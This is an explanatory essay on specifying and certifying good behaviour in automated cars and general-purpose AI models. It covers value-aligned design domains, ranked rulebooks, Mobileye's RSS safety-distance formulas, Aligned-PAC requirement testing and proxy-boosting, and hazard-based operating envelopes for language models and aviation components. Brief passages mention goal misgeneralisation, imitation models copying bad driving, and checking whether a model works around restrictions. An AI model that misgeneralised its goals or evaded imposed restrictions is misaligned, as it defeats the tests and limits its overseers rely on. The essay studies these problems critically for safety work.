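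The trip also shows a gap in the example. If the slow stretch does not count as normal traffic, an invariant fails. Neither exit condition covers that failure, so it is unclear who should decide what happens next.

The car transfers control thirty seconds before the exit for Z, which is about 1.1 km at 130 km/h. Rakow and colleagues want the car to explain the conflict to the person taking over, estimate the last moment a response would still help, and prepare a fallback manoeuvre. If the fallback is to brake at 4 m/s² and stop before the exit, the driver has about 25 seconds to respond. Driving past the exit would probably be a better fallback, since it would add a few minutes to the trip but not leave a stationary car on a highway.

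### What written priorities can and cannot settle

A VODD would give regulators and testers a statement of priorities to check. If one for Waymo's cars had ranked waiting for a school bus above making room for it, they might have found the wrong priority before any car passed a bus. A company that added freeways to its ODD would also have to say whether its city priorities still applied there.

Rakow and colleagues present no implementation or experiment, so there is no evidence yet that a VODD improves a car's behaviour. Damm and colleagues tested their conflict analysis in a small case study with a prototype, but the study did not involve value-aligned domains.

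Leaving goals unranked also hides part of the problem. The car in the example still had to choose between 110 and 130 km/h. If its planner chose by weighing emissions against time, those weights were the proxy that determined its behaviour, but the VODD does not include them.

Rakow and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say exactly what it means to uphold a value, or how often a car may disregard its obligations before people should call it misaligned. As an approximation, they suggest requiring a car to put the environment above efficiency for more than half the distance it travels. A car that drove economically for 66 km of the trip to Z would satisfy this however wastefully it drove the other 64 km, because the requirement doesn't limit how much harm the car may do when it ignores the environment.

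The design also needs someone who can take over. A private car may have a driver. For other vehicles, *Designing value-aligned autonomous vehicles* (2025), an AIhub post by the same researchers, suggests the passenger or a fleet management system. But a robotaxi passenger may be asleep or unable to drive, and remote assistance can fail when many cars need it at once. Some events leave no time for anyone to respond, such as a lorry about to lose its load, and Rakow and Schwammberger accept that the car would then have to decide alone.

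### The German ethics commission on dilemmas

In the example from AIhub's post, a dog runs in front of an automated car. The car can hit the dog, hit a roadside barrier, or swerve towards an oncoming automated car that might make room.

Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) published 20 rules that settle part of this case. Human life comes first, so a car must accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to people. If nobody would be hurt, protecting a highly developed animal takes priority over avoiding ordinary property damage. The car should therefore hit the barrier rather than the dog, but only if its passengers would be safe. Swerving towards the other car is hard to justify because it could injure people. AIhub's post describes both the swerve and the barrier as risking only material damage, which seems optimistic.

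Even this short ranking has difficult exceptions. The commission noted that damage to property might mean an oil spill from a road tanker or the collapse of a city's power grid, either of which could then hurt people. It adopted the rule anyway because it was technically feasible and offered the greatest potential for reducing accidents in most cases.

The commission concluded that nobody can write an ethically unquestionable general rule for choosing between one human life and another. It prohibited any distinction by age, gender or physical or mental condition, and any offsetting of victims against one another, but said that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. Its members could not agree on what a car should do when it can save only some of several people already in imminent danger. Kirchmair (2023) writes in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving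 Self-Driving Cars* that the commission's report helped lead to Germany's 2021 Autonomous Driving Act.

Rakow and colleagues cite the commission to support reserving some conflicts for people, and a VODD could do this by leaving life-and-death choices out of its scope. But the commission also wanted designers to make abrupt handovers virtually unnecessary, and required a vehicle to reach a safe condition without human help in an emergency. A car with one second left cannot transfer the choice to anyone. Designers can refuse to rank victims, but they still have to choose a fallback, such as braking in the lane, and that fallback determines who is at risk.

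The commission preferred to prevent such situations, partly by limiting vehicles to traffic environments they can control. An ordinary ODD can set that limit without ranking any values.

### Rulebooks as an alternative

Another approach ranks the rules themselves and always produces a decision. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe the method they used at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company. Each rule r gives an outcome x a violation score r(x), which is zero if x complies fully. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-ranked rule that x violates less.

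Suppose a car can pass a stationary vehicle closely within its lane, or leave more room by crossing the lane line. It crosses the line if clearance ranks above lane keeping, and stays in its lane if lane keeping ranks higher. If the two rules are unranked, the rulebook permits either, much as a VODD does with unranked goals. In tests with nuTonomy's research car, the company's planner produced both manoeuvres when engineers changed the ranking.

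Under a rulebook, no situation counts as impossible, so if every outcome is bad, the car chooses the least bad one instead of looking for someone to take over. This suits emergencies, but designers must settle in advance the conflicts that a VODD could leave to a person. nuTonomy's production software had about 15 rules, and Censi and colleagues estimated that covering every traffic rule in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including "do not scare farm animals". They argued that public debate, not engineers, should determine the priorities that concern safety and liability.

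*ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on how well rulebooks match human preferences. It presents 19 driving rules and compares their rankings with people's choices between pairs of manoeuvres in 92 scenarios. One fixed ranking agreed with people about 81% of the time. This is a good result, because a typical individual agreed with the group's overall preference only about 84% of the time.

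Choosing the best ranking for each scenario raised agreement to about 86%. In one scenario where pedestrians came close to the car, the fixed ranking favoured swerving to give them more room, while most people wanted the car to hold its course. This supports the idea behind the VODD that priorities should depend on context. But Chang and colleagues chose and scored these rankings using the same preferences, so the improvement may be smaller in new situations. The wording of a rule matters too. When they checked whether the car's centre, instead of its whole body, was on the correct side of the road, the rulebook's preference changed in 69 comparisons.

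Strict rankings are also hard to compute quickly. In *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026) instead gave four tiers of rules very different weights. Their planner replanned ten times a second in 150 simulated scenarios. It also records how far it relaxes each rule, which could help show whether a car entered a closed lane because of a wrong priority. But as in a reward function, a large enough benefit in a lower tier can still outweigh a violation in a higher one.

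Strict rankings have the opposite problem, because even a small improvement on a higher rule outweighs any loss on the rules below it. In one of nuTonomy's tests, engineers gave the planner false input in which two vehicles appeared about 12 m ahead and a crash was unavoidable. When all collisions counted equally, the car swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more distance to brake and would hit a vehicle at a lower speed. When avoiding collisions that were its own fault ranked higher, it stayed in its lane, which meant a faster crash with a vehicle driving on the wrong side. Its passengers would probably prefer the slower crash, but the people in the opposite lane, who had done nothing wrong, might not. Censi and colleagues say that ranking collisions by fault captures the concept of Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety.

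## Two mathematical specifications of good driving from Mobileye

A planner that ranks collisions by fault needs a definition of fault that a computer can apply while the car is moving. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed one called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a short set of rules with formulas for distance and braking. They worked at Mobileye, an Israeli company that supplies carmakers with driver-assistance and self-driving technology. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) instead describes good behaviour through a large population of requirements, and calculates how many a trained model has to pass before people can trust it on the rest.

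Shalev-Shwartz is Mobileye's chief technology officer. Shashua co-founded the company and will step down as chief executive once it appoints a successor, according to Chen (2026) in *Mobileye founder Amnon Shashua to step down as CEO*. The 2026 paper does not carry Mobileye's name and concerns AI systems in general, with driving as its main example.

### Rules for not causing a collision

No car can guarantee that it will never be in a collision. On a busy motorway, a car with others on every side has nowhere to go if one of them swerves into it, and the only sure way to avoid this is never to drive there. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore aim for a car that never causes a collision. They start from the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others, and turn it into five rules:

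- Do not hit another car from behind.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Do not insist on your right of way if someone else fails to give it.
- Take care where you cannot see well.
- Avoid any collision you can avoid without causing another.

Mobileye wanted the rules to agree with human judgement and to let the car drive normally. It also wanted to be able to prove that a car follows the rules, because it thought test mileage could never be enough. Showing that a car causes at most one death per billion hours of driving would take about 30 billion miles of test driving.

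For the rule about hitting a car from behind, the minimum safe distance is

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b_r) − v_f² / (2b_f)

or zero if the result is negative.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| d | Gap between the front of the rear car and the back of the front car | To be calculated |
| v_r | Speed of the rear car | 25 m/s (90 km/h) |
| v_f | Speed of the front car | 25 m/s |
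| ρ | Response time of the rear car | 0.5 s |
| a | Hardest acceleration of the rear car during the response time | 3 m/s² |
| b_r | Braking that the rear car is sure to achieve | 5 m/s² |
| b_f | Hardest braking to expect from the front car | 8 m/s² |

The formula adds the distance the rear car covers before it begins to brake to the distance it then needs to stop, and subtracts the front car's stopping distance. It allows for bad luck, since the rear car may be accelerating just as the front car brakes. With the example values,

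d = 12.5 + 0.4 + 70.2 − 39.1 = 44 m

At 25 m/s this is a gap of about 1.8 seconds, slightly less than the two seconds that drivers often learn to leave. This figure depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Change to the example | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| None | 44 m |
| Response time of 0.2 s | 32 m |
| Response time of 1 s | 66 m |
| Rear car is sure of only 4 m/s² | 62 m |
| Front car may brake at 10 m/s² | 52 m |
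| Front car may stop instantly | 83 m |

Other formulas cover sideways distance, junctions and pedestrians. Two cars are in a dangerous situation only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways. Each must then make what the paper calls a proper response. A car that has come too close to the one ahead may take its response time, but must then brake at a rate of at least b_r until the distance is safe again or it has stopped. A car that is cutting in must stop moving sideways.

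### What RSS guarantees

The proof of the rule for following another car is by induction. A car starts at a safe distance from the car in front. If the distance becomes unsafe, the proper response restores it or stops the car before the two cars can touch, because the safe distance includes exactly enough room to do so. The car is then safe again, and the same argument applies to the next dangerous moment. A car that always responds properly will therefore never hit the car in front, as long as that car doesn't reverse or brake harder than b_f. If every road user follows the full set of rules, there are no collisions.

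The calculation is also simple enough for the car to run while driving. The car works out its proper response to each neighbour separately and obeys the strictest limit, so it doesn't have to predict how the neighbours will react to one another.

Within these limits, the planner can still use a reward for comfort, speed and progress. But the safe distance is not a term in that reward, so saving time can never make up for coming too close. This avoids the main fault Knox and colleagues found in published reward functions, where enough progress could outweigh a crash.

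Designers still have to trade safety against convenience, but they now do so by choosing parameters. If they assume the car in front might brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8, their car must follow 8 m farther back in traffic, but it is safe in a few more emergencies. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values. Mobileye has also argued that such trade-offs should be transparent, so that society can have a say in them.

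### Assumptions about other people

According to *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), a formal introduction to the method, the guarantee covers anything other road users do "within a prescribed range". RSS allows cars to assume, for instance, that a vehicle hidden behind a building is not approaching at an extreme speed. A car may also approach a crossing at normal speed while a pedestrian waits at a red signal. If the pedestrian steps out too late for the car to stop, the car is not responsible.

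A critic could object that people do brake harder and step out later than the rules assume. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) replies that planning for the best brakes on the road would mean treating every car ahead as a racing car and leaving extremely long gaps. Human drivers also constantly make assumptions about others. These are fair reasons to have limits, but they do not show where to set them.

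A wrong limit can have serious consequences. In the example, suppose the front car brakes at 9 m/s² instead of 8. In the worst case the rear car needs 48 m but has only 44 m, so it hits the front car at about 24 km/h. Under RSS the front car is then responsible, even if its driver braked to save a child, because its proper response was to brake no harder than 8 m/s². Most people would want the rear car to have left more room, whoever was to blame.

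Responsibility can also be unclear. *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (2018) points out that once delays are included in the calculation, two cars may disagree about when the situation became dangerous, and some collisions may have no such moment. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concede a similar problem when something blocks the view. Suppose a car swerves at the last moment around a stationary vehicle, and the car behind it cannot stop in time and hits that vehicle. The car behind was entitled to assume that the one ahead was keeping a safe distance, and the one ahead was not in the collision, so it is not clear that either is responsible. They reply that the collision could not have happened if everyone had followed the rules, which is true but does little to settle who was responsible.

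### Brakes, ice and smaller operating domains

Koopman, Osyk and Weast examined the formula in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019), from a joint project funded by Intel, then Mobileye's parent company. They found an error that appears when the rear car has the better brakes. The original formula compares only where the two cars stop, so it can miss a collision that happens before then.

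Suppose a car that can brake at 8 m/s² follows a lorry that can brake at only 5 m/s², with the other values as before. The car would stop in a shorter distance than the lorry, so the formula gives a safe distance of zero. But the gap shrinks by 1 m during the half-second response time and by another 2.7 m before the car slows to the lorry's speed, so the car needs a gap of at least 3.7 m. Koopman and colleagues added a term that covers this case and confirmed the original formula for ordinary cases.

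A harder problem is that the car lacks the values to put into the formula. Its own brakes may be hot or wet, and the road may slope. In snow, the car ahead may brake on a cleared track while the follower's tyres are on ice half a metre to the side. Koopman and colleagues calculated safe distances at 25 m/s ranging from 1.4 m to 727 m, depending on how hard they assumed each car would brake. A car that always kept the longest of these distances would be impractical on a dry road.

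They propose dividing the operational design domain (ODD) into many small pieces, which they call micro-ODDs. One might cover a flat, dry, divided highway at 54 to 56 mph, and another any hill with patches of ice. Engineers calculate the worst case within each micro-ODD, and the car switches between them as conditions change. In a micro-ODD where the following car can always brake at 0.6 g or more and the lead car cannot brake harder than 1 g, the safe distance at 25 m/s is about 40 m.

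Micro-ODDs also let a company gradually widen a car's abilities. It could start with a car that drives below 20 km/h in a broad range of conditions, then add micro-ODDs that allow higher speeds where engineers have shown those speeds to be safe. The proof for each micro-ODD holds only if the car has correctly identified which one it is in, so the uncertainty is now in that identification rather than in the formula. Koopman and colleagues suggest using probabilities to identify the micro-ODD. If a ball rolls into the street, for example, the car should expect a child to follow and should slow down sharply.

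RSS also assumes that the car perceives its surroundings correctly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues handle sensor errors separately, with independent systems that check each other. One RSS rule forbids a stationary car to start moving while the situation is dangerous. This rule would probably have stopped Cruise's robotaxi in San Francisco from setting off, but only if its software had detected that the woman was underneath.

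Even with perfect sensors, avoiding blame for collisions is only part of driving well. A car could break Texas law by passing a stopped school bus, even if it moved slowly enough to stop for any child and so caused no collision. It could also keep every safe distance while making cyclists miserable. RSS therefore specifies one human goal, more exactly than most are specified, and leaves the others to the reward.

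### When better imitation means worse driving

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua had long been sceptical of training one neural network to do everything. In *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (2016), they gave examples in which an end-to-end model needs exponentially more training data than a system made of separate, meaningful parts. According to CTech's *Mobileye's Mathematical Approach is the Key to the Autonomous Vehicle Revolution*, Shalev-Shwartz later said Mobileye relied on mathematical rules because deep learning could not do the task at the time.

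End-to-end models have since become common, and many learn by imitating human drivers. Such a model assigns a probability to each path the car might take, and training raises the probability of the path the human driver took. The usual penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of that probability, so it is zero when the model gives the driver's path a probability of 1.

Imitating human drivers is a proxy for driving safely and comfortably, and it fails when people drive badly. Many drivers roll through stop signs, so a model that copies them well will do the same. Mobileye gave this example in 2024, when it described the alignment problem in driving as a tendency to prefer common but incorrect behaviour to rare but correct behaviour.

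A less obvious problem arises even if the human drivers are faultless. On a wide road, drivers may keep a little to the left or a little to the right, and both are fine. The model cannot predict which they will do, so its score suffers on every such scene, and it can always improve that score slightly by matching more closely how often drivers keep to each side. Rare hazards have almost no effect on the average score.

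This can favour the wrong model, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose drivers on wide roads keep left half the time and right the other half. One scene in 10,000 contains an obstacle, and drivers always go around it.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction on a wide road | 50% left, 50% right | 60% left, 40% right |
| Average loss on wide roads | 0.6931 | 0.7136 |
| Probability of going around an obstacle | 50% | 99% |
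| Loss at an obstacle | 0.6931 | 0.0101 |
| Average loss over all scenes | 0.6931 | 0.7135 |

Model A has the lower loss, so a developer who judged the models only by how well they imitate would choose it. If the car picks its path according to these probabilities, Model A hits half the obstacles it meets and Model B hits one in a hundred. Model B would have the lower loss only if obstacles appeared in more than about one scene in 34.

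More data may correct this only slowly. In Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, the model is a simple network that sees one common, ambiguous kind of scene and many rare ones. After T training steps, the useful signal about a rare scene with probability p has grown in proportion to pT. The ambiguous scenes also push the network about at random, even when it already predicts them as well as possible, and this noise grows in proportion to √(T/d), where d is the number of dimensions in the input. The signal stands out from the noise only when

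T ≳ 1 / (d p²)

A scene ten times as rare therefore takes a hundred times as much training. The result comes from an artificial example with a small network, so it doesn't measure how fast real driving models learn. The paper conjectures, without proof, that deeper networks would do even worse.

### Many requirements instead of one score

*Alignment via Generalization* replaces the single imitation score with a collection of requirements, each with its own three-part proxy. The loss, ℓ, scores the model's behaviour in one situation. The distribution, D, specifies which situations to test and how often each should appear. The threshold, τ, is the highest average loss that people will accept.

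Here are three invented requirements for the two models. Because both models imitate people, suppose that both roll through 30% of stop signs.

| Requirement | Loss ℓ | Situations D | Threshold τ | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driving | Imitation loss | Everyday roads | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Obstacles | Chance of hitting one | Only scenes with obstacles | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
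| Stop signs | Share passed without a full stop | Only junctions with stop signs | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Model A now fails two requirements and Model B fails one. Model A's slight advantage on everyday roads makes no difference, because both models are within the threshold there. Obstacles count fully even if they are rare on the road, because their requirement has its own distribution.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua call the general framework Aligned-PAC learning. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a standard theory of when a model that does well on sampled examples will also do well on new ones of the same kind. Aligned-PAC learning asks the same question about requirements. Its objective is to find a model h that minimises

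P_(ℓ,D,τ)∼T [ E_x∼D ℓ(h, x) > τ ]

T is the whole population of requirements, with a weight for each. The expression E_x∼D ℓ(h, x) is the model's average loss over situations x drawn from D. The objective is therefore the probability that the model fails a requirement drawn at random from T. If T contained only the requirements in the table, weighted equally, the objective would be 2/3 for Model A and 1/3 for Model B.

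Designers train the model on some requirements and hold others back. If the model has learned only to satisfy the training requirements, it should fail many of those held back. This makes alignment a question of generalisation, and the paper cites earlier work on goal misgeneralisation.

### What 600 passed tests can certify

The paper's simplest guarantee is for a finished model that passes every test. Testers draw n requirements at random from the population, and k new situations for each. They accept the model only if its average loss is within the threshold on all n requirements. The theorem, which assumes losses and thresholds between 0 and 1, sets

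k = ln 2 / (2γ²)

n = 2 ln(1/δ) / ε

with both rounded up. Here γ is the margin by which a requirement has to be missed before it counts, ε is the share of requirements the model may miss by more than that margin, and δ is the permitted chance of accepting a model that misses more.

Suppose a regulator wants 95% confidence that the model misses at most 1% of requirements by more than 0.1. Then γ = 0.1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05:

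k = 0.693 / 0.02 = 34.7, so 35 situations per requirement

n = 2 × 2.996 / 0.01 = 599.1, so 600 requirements

The 600 draws, with 35 situations each, total 21,000 situations. With 35 situations, a requirement that the model misses by more than 0.1 has at most about an even chance of passing by luck. If the model misses more than 1% of requirements by that much, each draw has at least a 0.5% chance of exposing a miss. The chance that 600 draws expose nothing is then at most about 0.995^600, or 5%. This is the 3/n rule for miles without a failure, with twice as many tests because each test catches only half the failures.

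Testers don't need to know how the model works, how large it is or how it learned. But they have to freeze the model before they draw the requirements. If it fails and its developers change it, the testers have to draw new requirements.

The certificate is weaker than it may sound. A margin of 0.1 is large for the obstacle requirement, since a car that hit 12% of obstacles would exceed the threshold by only 0.1. Reducing the margin to 0.01 takes 3,466 situations per requirement, or about 2 million in all.

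A car can also fail one requirement every time and still stay within the permitted 1%. Suppose the requirement to wait for a school bus has a weight of 1 in 1,000. The chance that it never comes up in 600 draws is 0.999^600, or about 55%, so a car that never waited for a school bus could easily get the certificate.

The test can also reject good models. Model B hits 1% of obstacles, which is below the 2% threshold, but a single hit in 35 tries is a rate of 2.9%. Model B has a 30% chance of at least one hit in 35 tries, so it would often fail the test despite meeting the requirement. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua say that the test protects against accepting bad models but does not guarantee that good ones are accepted.

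They also show how to measure the difference between a model's performance on its training requirements and on the whole population of requirements. For each requirement the model misses, they square the amount by which its loss exceeds the threshold, and they count zero for the rest. The misalignment gap is the average of these values over the population minus their average over the training requirements, so a large gap means that success in training was misleading.

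The simpler method estimates the gap to within 0.1, with 95% confidence, from 3,506 new requirements and 70,120 situations. Misses are squared before they are averaged, so a model that misses every requirement by 0.3 has an average of only 0.09, and an accuracy of 0.1 is too coarse for most purposes. An accuracy of 0.01 requires about 350,000 requirements and 70 million situations.

A more elaborate method combines many rough checks with a few careful ones. Increasing the accuracy tenfold then requires 100 times as many situations instead of 1,000 times as many, and the paper proves that no method can improve on that rate in the worst case. With the sample sizes in the proof, however, this method needs fewer situations than the simpler one only when the permitted error is about 0.0015 or less.

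### Training a model to meet every requirement

Testing can reject a model but doesn't produce a better one. For that, the paper offers proxy-boosting, which trains a series of models and gives more weight to the requirements that the latest one fails. It starts with equal weights and repeats three steps:

1. Train a model to minimise the weighted average loss.
2. Test it on new situations for each training requirement.
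3. Multiply each requirement's weight by e^(ηv), where v is the measured loss minus the threshold and η sets how fast the weights change. Then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the first model is Model A, the only requirements are ordinary driving and obstacles, and η is 1. Model A is 0.48 over the threshold on obstacles and 0.03 under it on ordinary driving. The weight of the obstacle requirement rises from 50% to about 62%, so avoiding obstacles counts for more in the next model.

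The final system keeps all the models and picks one at random for each trip. Under the paper's assumptions, its average loss is within the threshold on every training requirement, with high probability.

The main assumptions are demanding. At least one model of the chosen type has to satisfy every requirement with a margin. This fails if two requirements conflict, for example if one rewards copying how people drive at stop signs and another requires a full stop. Training also has to find a nearly optimal model for every set of weights that comes up, which nobody can guarantee for a large neural network. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua present this second condition as an assumption that captures what practitioners already hope for.

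The number of rounds could be another obstacle. With 600 training requirements, 95% confidence and 0.1 of slack left after training errors, the paper's recommended settings take about 30,000 rounds, each of which trains a model. Even with unlimited test situations in each round, the general bound is still about 2,300 rounds. These numbers are enough to guarantee success, so fewer rounds might work in practice, but the paper reports no experiment showing how many.

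The guarantee also applies only to the average over the random choice of model. Suppose 99 models never hit an obstacle and one always does. The average is 1%, which is within the threshold, even though the hundredth model is unsafe for its passengers. Designers could test each model separately, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that each would pass.

### Choosing the requirements

Every guarantee in the paper holds only for the chosen population of requirements. If nobody includes a requirement about floodwater, the certificate provides no evidence about floods, just as the designer's reward in *Inverse Reward Design* provided none about lava. A long list may not help much if most of the requirements are near-duplicates. The weights also determine which failures fit within the permitted 1%.

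Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI agent could propose requirements, build the test situations and look for gaps by studying a model's failures. *Driving The Long Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) describes a similar agent, Meteor, that Mobileye already uses in-house, and separates finding failures from fixing them. But an AI that writes the tests may have the same blind spots as the model that takes them. If it adapts its requirements to the model's weaknesses, it may find more failures, but the guarantees don't apply because it is no longer drawing from a fixed population.

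The paper also does not establish when a model trained on some requirements will satisfy others. The 600 tests can show that a particular model has generalised, but not how many requirements its developers should have trained it on. Proxy-boosting covers only the requirements used in training. Simple bounds exist when developers choose from a limited list of models, but the paper has no useful bound for large neural networks.

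### From proving the rules to sampling them

In 2017, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues described the argument that a car which passes a set of scenarios will also pass similar ones as "weak at best". They worried that developers would fit the car to the tests. The 2026 proposal relies on a similar argument but strengthens it by drawing the tests at random from a defined population and hiding them from the learner. That answers their worry, but it does not show that the population resembles the situations a car will meet.

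The guarantee has also changed form. RSS forbids certain behaviour outright, and the consequences of its rules can be proved, provided that the sensors are right and other people stay within the assumed limits. Aligned-PAC learning tolerates some failures and estimates how common they are, but it can cover goals that nobody has a formula for, such as leaving a cyclist enough room to feel comfortable, as long as someone can score examples. It can also test the whole system at once, so perception errors count against the car whenever they affect the result.

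The two approaches could work together. One requirement in the population could be to keep the RSS distance, and its loss could be the share of time spent too close. A designer who wanted the rule to always hold would still have to build it into the planner, because passing the test shows only that violations are probably uncommon.

When a company widens the ODD to include freeways, the RSS formula still applies, although the braking values may need to change. A certificate from city streets doesn't carry over, because the requirements and the situations have both changed, so testers have to draw new situations. Neither method would have kept Waymo's cars out of closed freeway lanes unless someone had first specified that they should stay out.

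## Operating ranges for general-purpose AI models

Unlike an automated car, a general-purpose AI model has no single main task. The same language model can summarise a contract for one person and suggest a diagnosis to another, and its developer may not have planned for either. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) nevertheless proposes giving such models an operational design domain (ODD). Khlaaf wrote the paper at the security company Trail of Bits, partly for auditors and for organisations that use models they did not build.

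### Five categories and one hazard

Roads, weather and speed limits are mostly irrelevant to a chatbot, so Khlaaf replaces them with five categories. One of her examples is a program that looks for skin cancer in images.

| Category | What it covers | Skin-cancer example |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The field in which people use the system | Human health |
| Users and agents | The people involved, including those whose data the system uses | End user |
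| Vector | The part of the system or its surroundings where the hazard arises | Training data |
| Protected characteristics | Traits such as race, disability and language | Race |
| Assets | What an organisation has to protect, such as data, money and computing power | Data |

The hazard is that the training data does not properly represent some groups of people. When somebody uses the program on skin that isn't white, it may miss a cancer or label the cancer benign. Khlaaf rates this hazard 2B. The 2 means "critical", the second most severe of four grades, and the B means "probable", the second most frequent of five. Assessors then propose a remedy, rate the hazard again, and repeat until the remaining risk is acceptable.

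The rating is debatable. A missed skin cancer can kill, and death counts as "catastrophic" on Khlaaf's own scale, which would make the hazard 1B. The entry also names the end user as the person at risk, but if a doctor runs the program, that person is the patient. A hospital is better off having these arguments before it buys the program.

Collecting more varied images would be a better remedy than restricting this program's ODD to white skin. Restricting a medical program's ODD can exclude people, whereas restricting a car's mostly excludes places and times. The restriction to white skin would make the document accurate, but patients with darker skin would get no benefit from the program, and a clinic that ignored the restriction would still miss their cancers.

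Khlaaf's categories also differ from a driving ODD because they do not separate permitted conditions from the rest. The skin-cancer entry describes what could go wrong but does not specify whether anyone may use the program on darker skin, so assessors still have to decide that themselves.

### Assessing one application at a time

Khlaaf argues that most audits examine a model's general properties without considering where people will use it. She considers the risks of general-purpose models intractable to evaluate without a stated operating envelope, because these models have too many applications, each with its own risks. She therefore wants each intended use assessed separately.

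Khlaaf's lists contain 17 applications, 16 kinds of user or human role, 19 protected characteristics and 7 assets, which makes 36,176 combinations before counting vectors. Fixing the application reduces that to 2,128. Many combinations will be irrelevant, but she asks assessors to consider all the categories and how they interact, and one combination can contain several hazards.

She compares this with aviation, where authorities approve a particular aircraft design against specific airworthiness requirements. Nobody has a standard way to approve a generic vehicle for every domain, and she thinks insisting on solving the equivalent problem for AI first would be unproductive.

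Checking every use of a general-purpose model can fairly be called intractable, but evaluators can check a sample of uses instead, as in Aligned-PAC learning. They still need an operating envelope to define which uses to sample from.

The comparison with aircraft is also limited because AI developers sell general-purpose models, whereas manufacturers don't sell generic vehicles. People will use these models in ways that nobody has assessed, so assessments of individual uses need to be combined with tests of behaviour that matters in many applications, such as whether a model works around restrictions.

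### Whether an aligned system can be unsafe

Khlaaf also objects to treating alignment as a form of safety. In the definition she cites, value alignment means designing AI systems so that their goals and behaviour match human values. She classes this as a requirement, a statement of what somebody wants the system to do. Safety engineers, by contrast, try to prevent a system from harming people, property or the natural environment, including harm it causes by doing exactly what it was specified to do. In her view, equating alignment with safety has let developers neglect safety.

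In one of her examples, a car must get into the correct lane before a turn. It could do this by forcing its way in, so she adds a safety requirement that the car must not cross a lane boundary if this would make another road user, travelling at a legal speed, brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 m/s².

A defender of alignment could reply that the first requirement was a bad statement of what people want, since hardly anyone who wants a car to turn left also wants it to push other drivers aside. On this view, choosing the wrong intention is as much a part of the alignment problem as failing to carry out the right one. *Scopes of Alignment* (Varshney, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2025) makes the related criticism that current practice concentrates on the person who acts and neglects the person acted upon, and proposes adding the rule of treating others as they would like to be treated.

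Much of this disagreement depends on whose wishes count. A model that writes persuasive scam messages for a criminal does what its user intends. If alignment means only matching the user's intention, Khlaaf is right that an aligned system can be dangerous. If alignment also includes what the victims want, the same model is badly misaligned. The second definition is better, but a developer could easily test a model against the first and advertise it as meeting the second.

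Even with the broader meaning, much of Khlaaf's argument still holds, because many harms are unintended. In another of her examples, a calculation error sets a car's speed limit to an invalid value and the car accelerates out of control. The developers of a skin-cancer program presumably want it to work for everybody. A broad definition of alignment includes these harms but, unlike hazard analysis, provides no method for finding them.

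Safety engineers can't avoid value judgements either. Khlaaf defines safety as preventing "undesirable" as well as harmful effects, so somebody has to decide what is undesirable and how much risk to tolerate. For example, her lane-change rule protects only people who keep to the speed limit, whereas UN Regulation No. 157 requires a car to allow for approaching drivers who are speeding.

### Machine learning with a narrow task in aviation

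The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) applies the idea to machine learning in aircraft and air traffic control. In its 2024 concept paper, an operational domain covers the conditions for the whole system, much as an operational design domain (ODD) does in driving. EASA's ODD covers only the machine-learning component, in more detail. Developers use it to select training data and to monitor the data the component receives in operation. Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023), in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, contrast this kind of ODD with the scenario-based one used for cars.

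The tasks are narrow. One example from the concept paper, which AINonline (2024) quotes, is guidance for landing on hard-surface runways in daytime visual conditions. Another is collision avoidance, a common test case. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) uses it to try out a method for writing these ODDs. The existing system ACAS X advises pilots how to avoid another aircraft by consulting a precalculated table. The table is too large to store easily on certified aircraft computers, so engineers have tried replacing it with neural networks, which take up less memory but introduce errors. A hybrid design called Safety Net saves memory while keeping the data correct.

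The ODD for such a component gives the range of each input and how often different values occur. Developers also have to define what the component does when an input falls outside the data it learned from. If a network has three inputs and engineers divide each into 100 values, for example, there are a million combinations, and a computer can check the network's output against the original table for every one. If the stated range for closing speed ends at 1,200 knots, the aircraft can detect with a single comparison that 1,300 is outside it.

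Language models have no comparable check. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10⁹⁴ messages of 20 words. Most are nonsense, but nobody has a table of correct answers for the rest, or a number that shows when a message is outside the intended range.

EASA's concept paper also limits what a system may do, through an "allocation scheme" that lists all the tasks people may assign to it. For instance, a system that manages altitude might control the flaps and thrust but have no access to anything unrelated to altitude. Such a limit is easier to apply to general-purpose models than a list of conditions, because engineers can enforce it without predicting every input.

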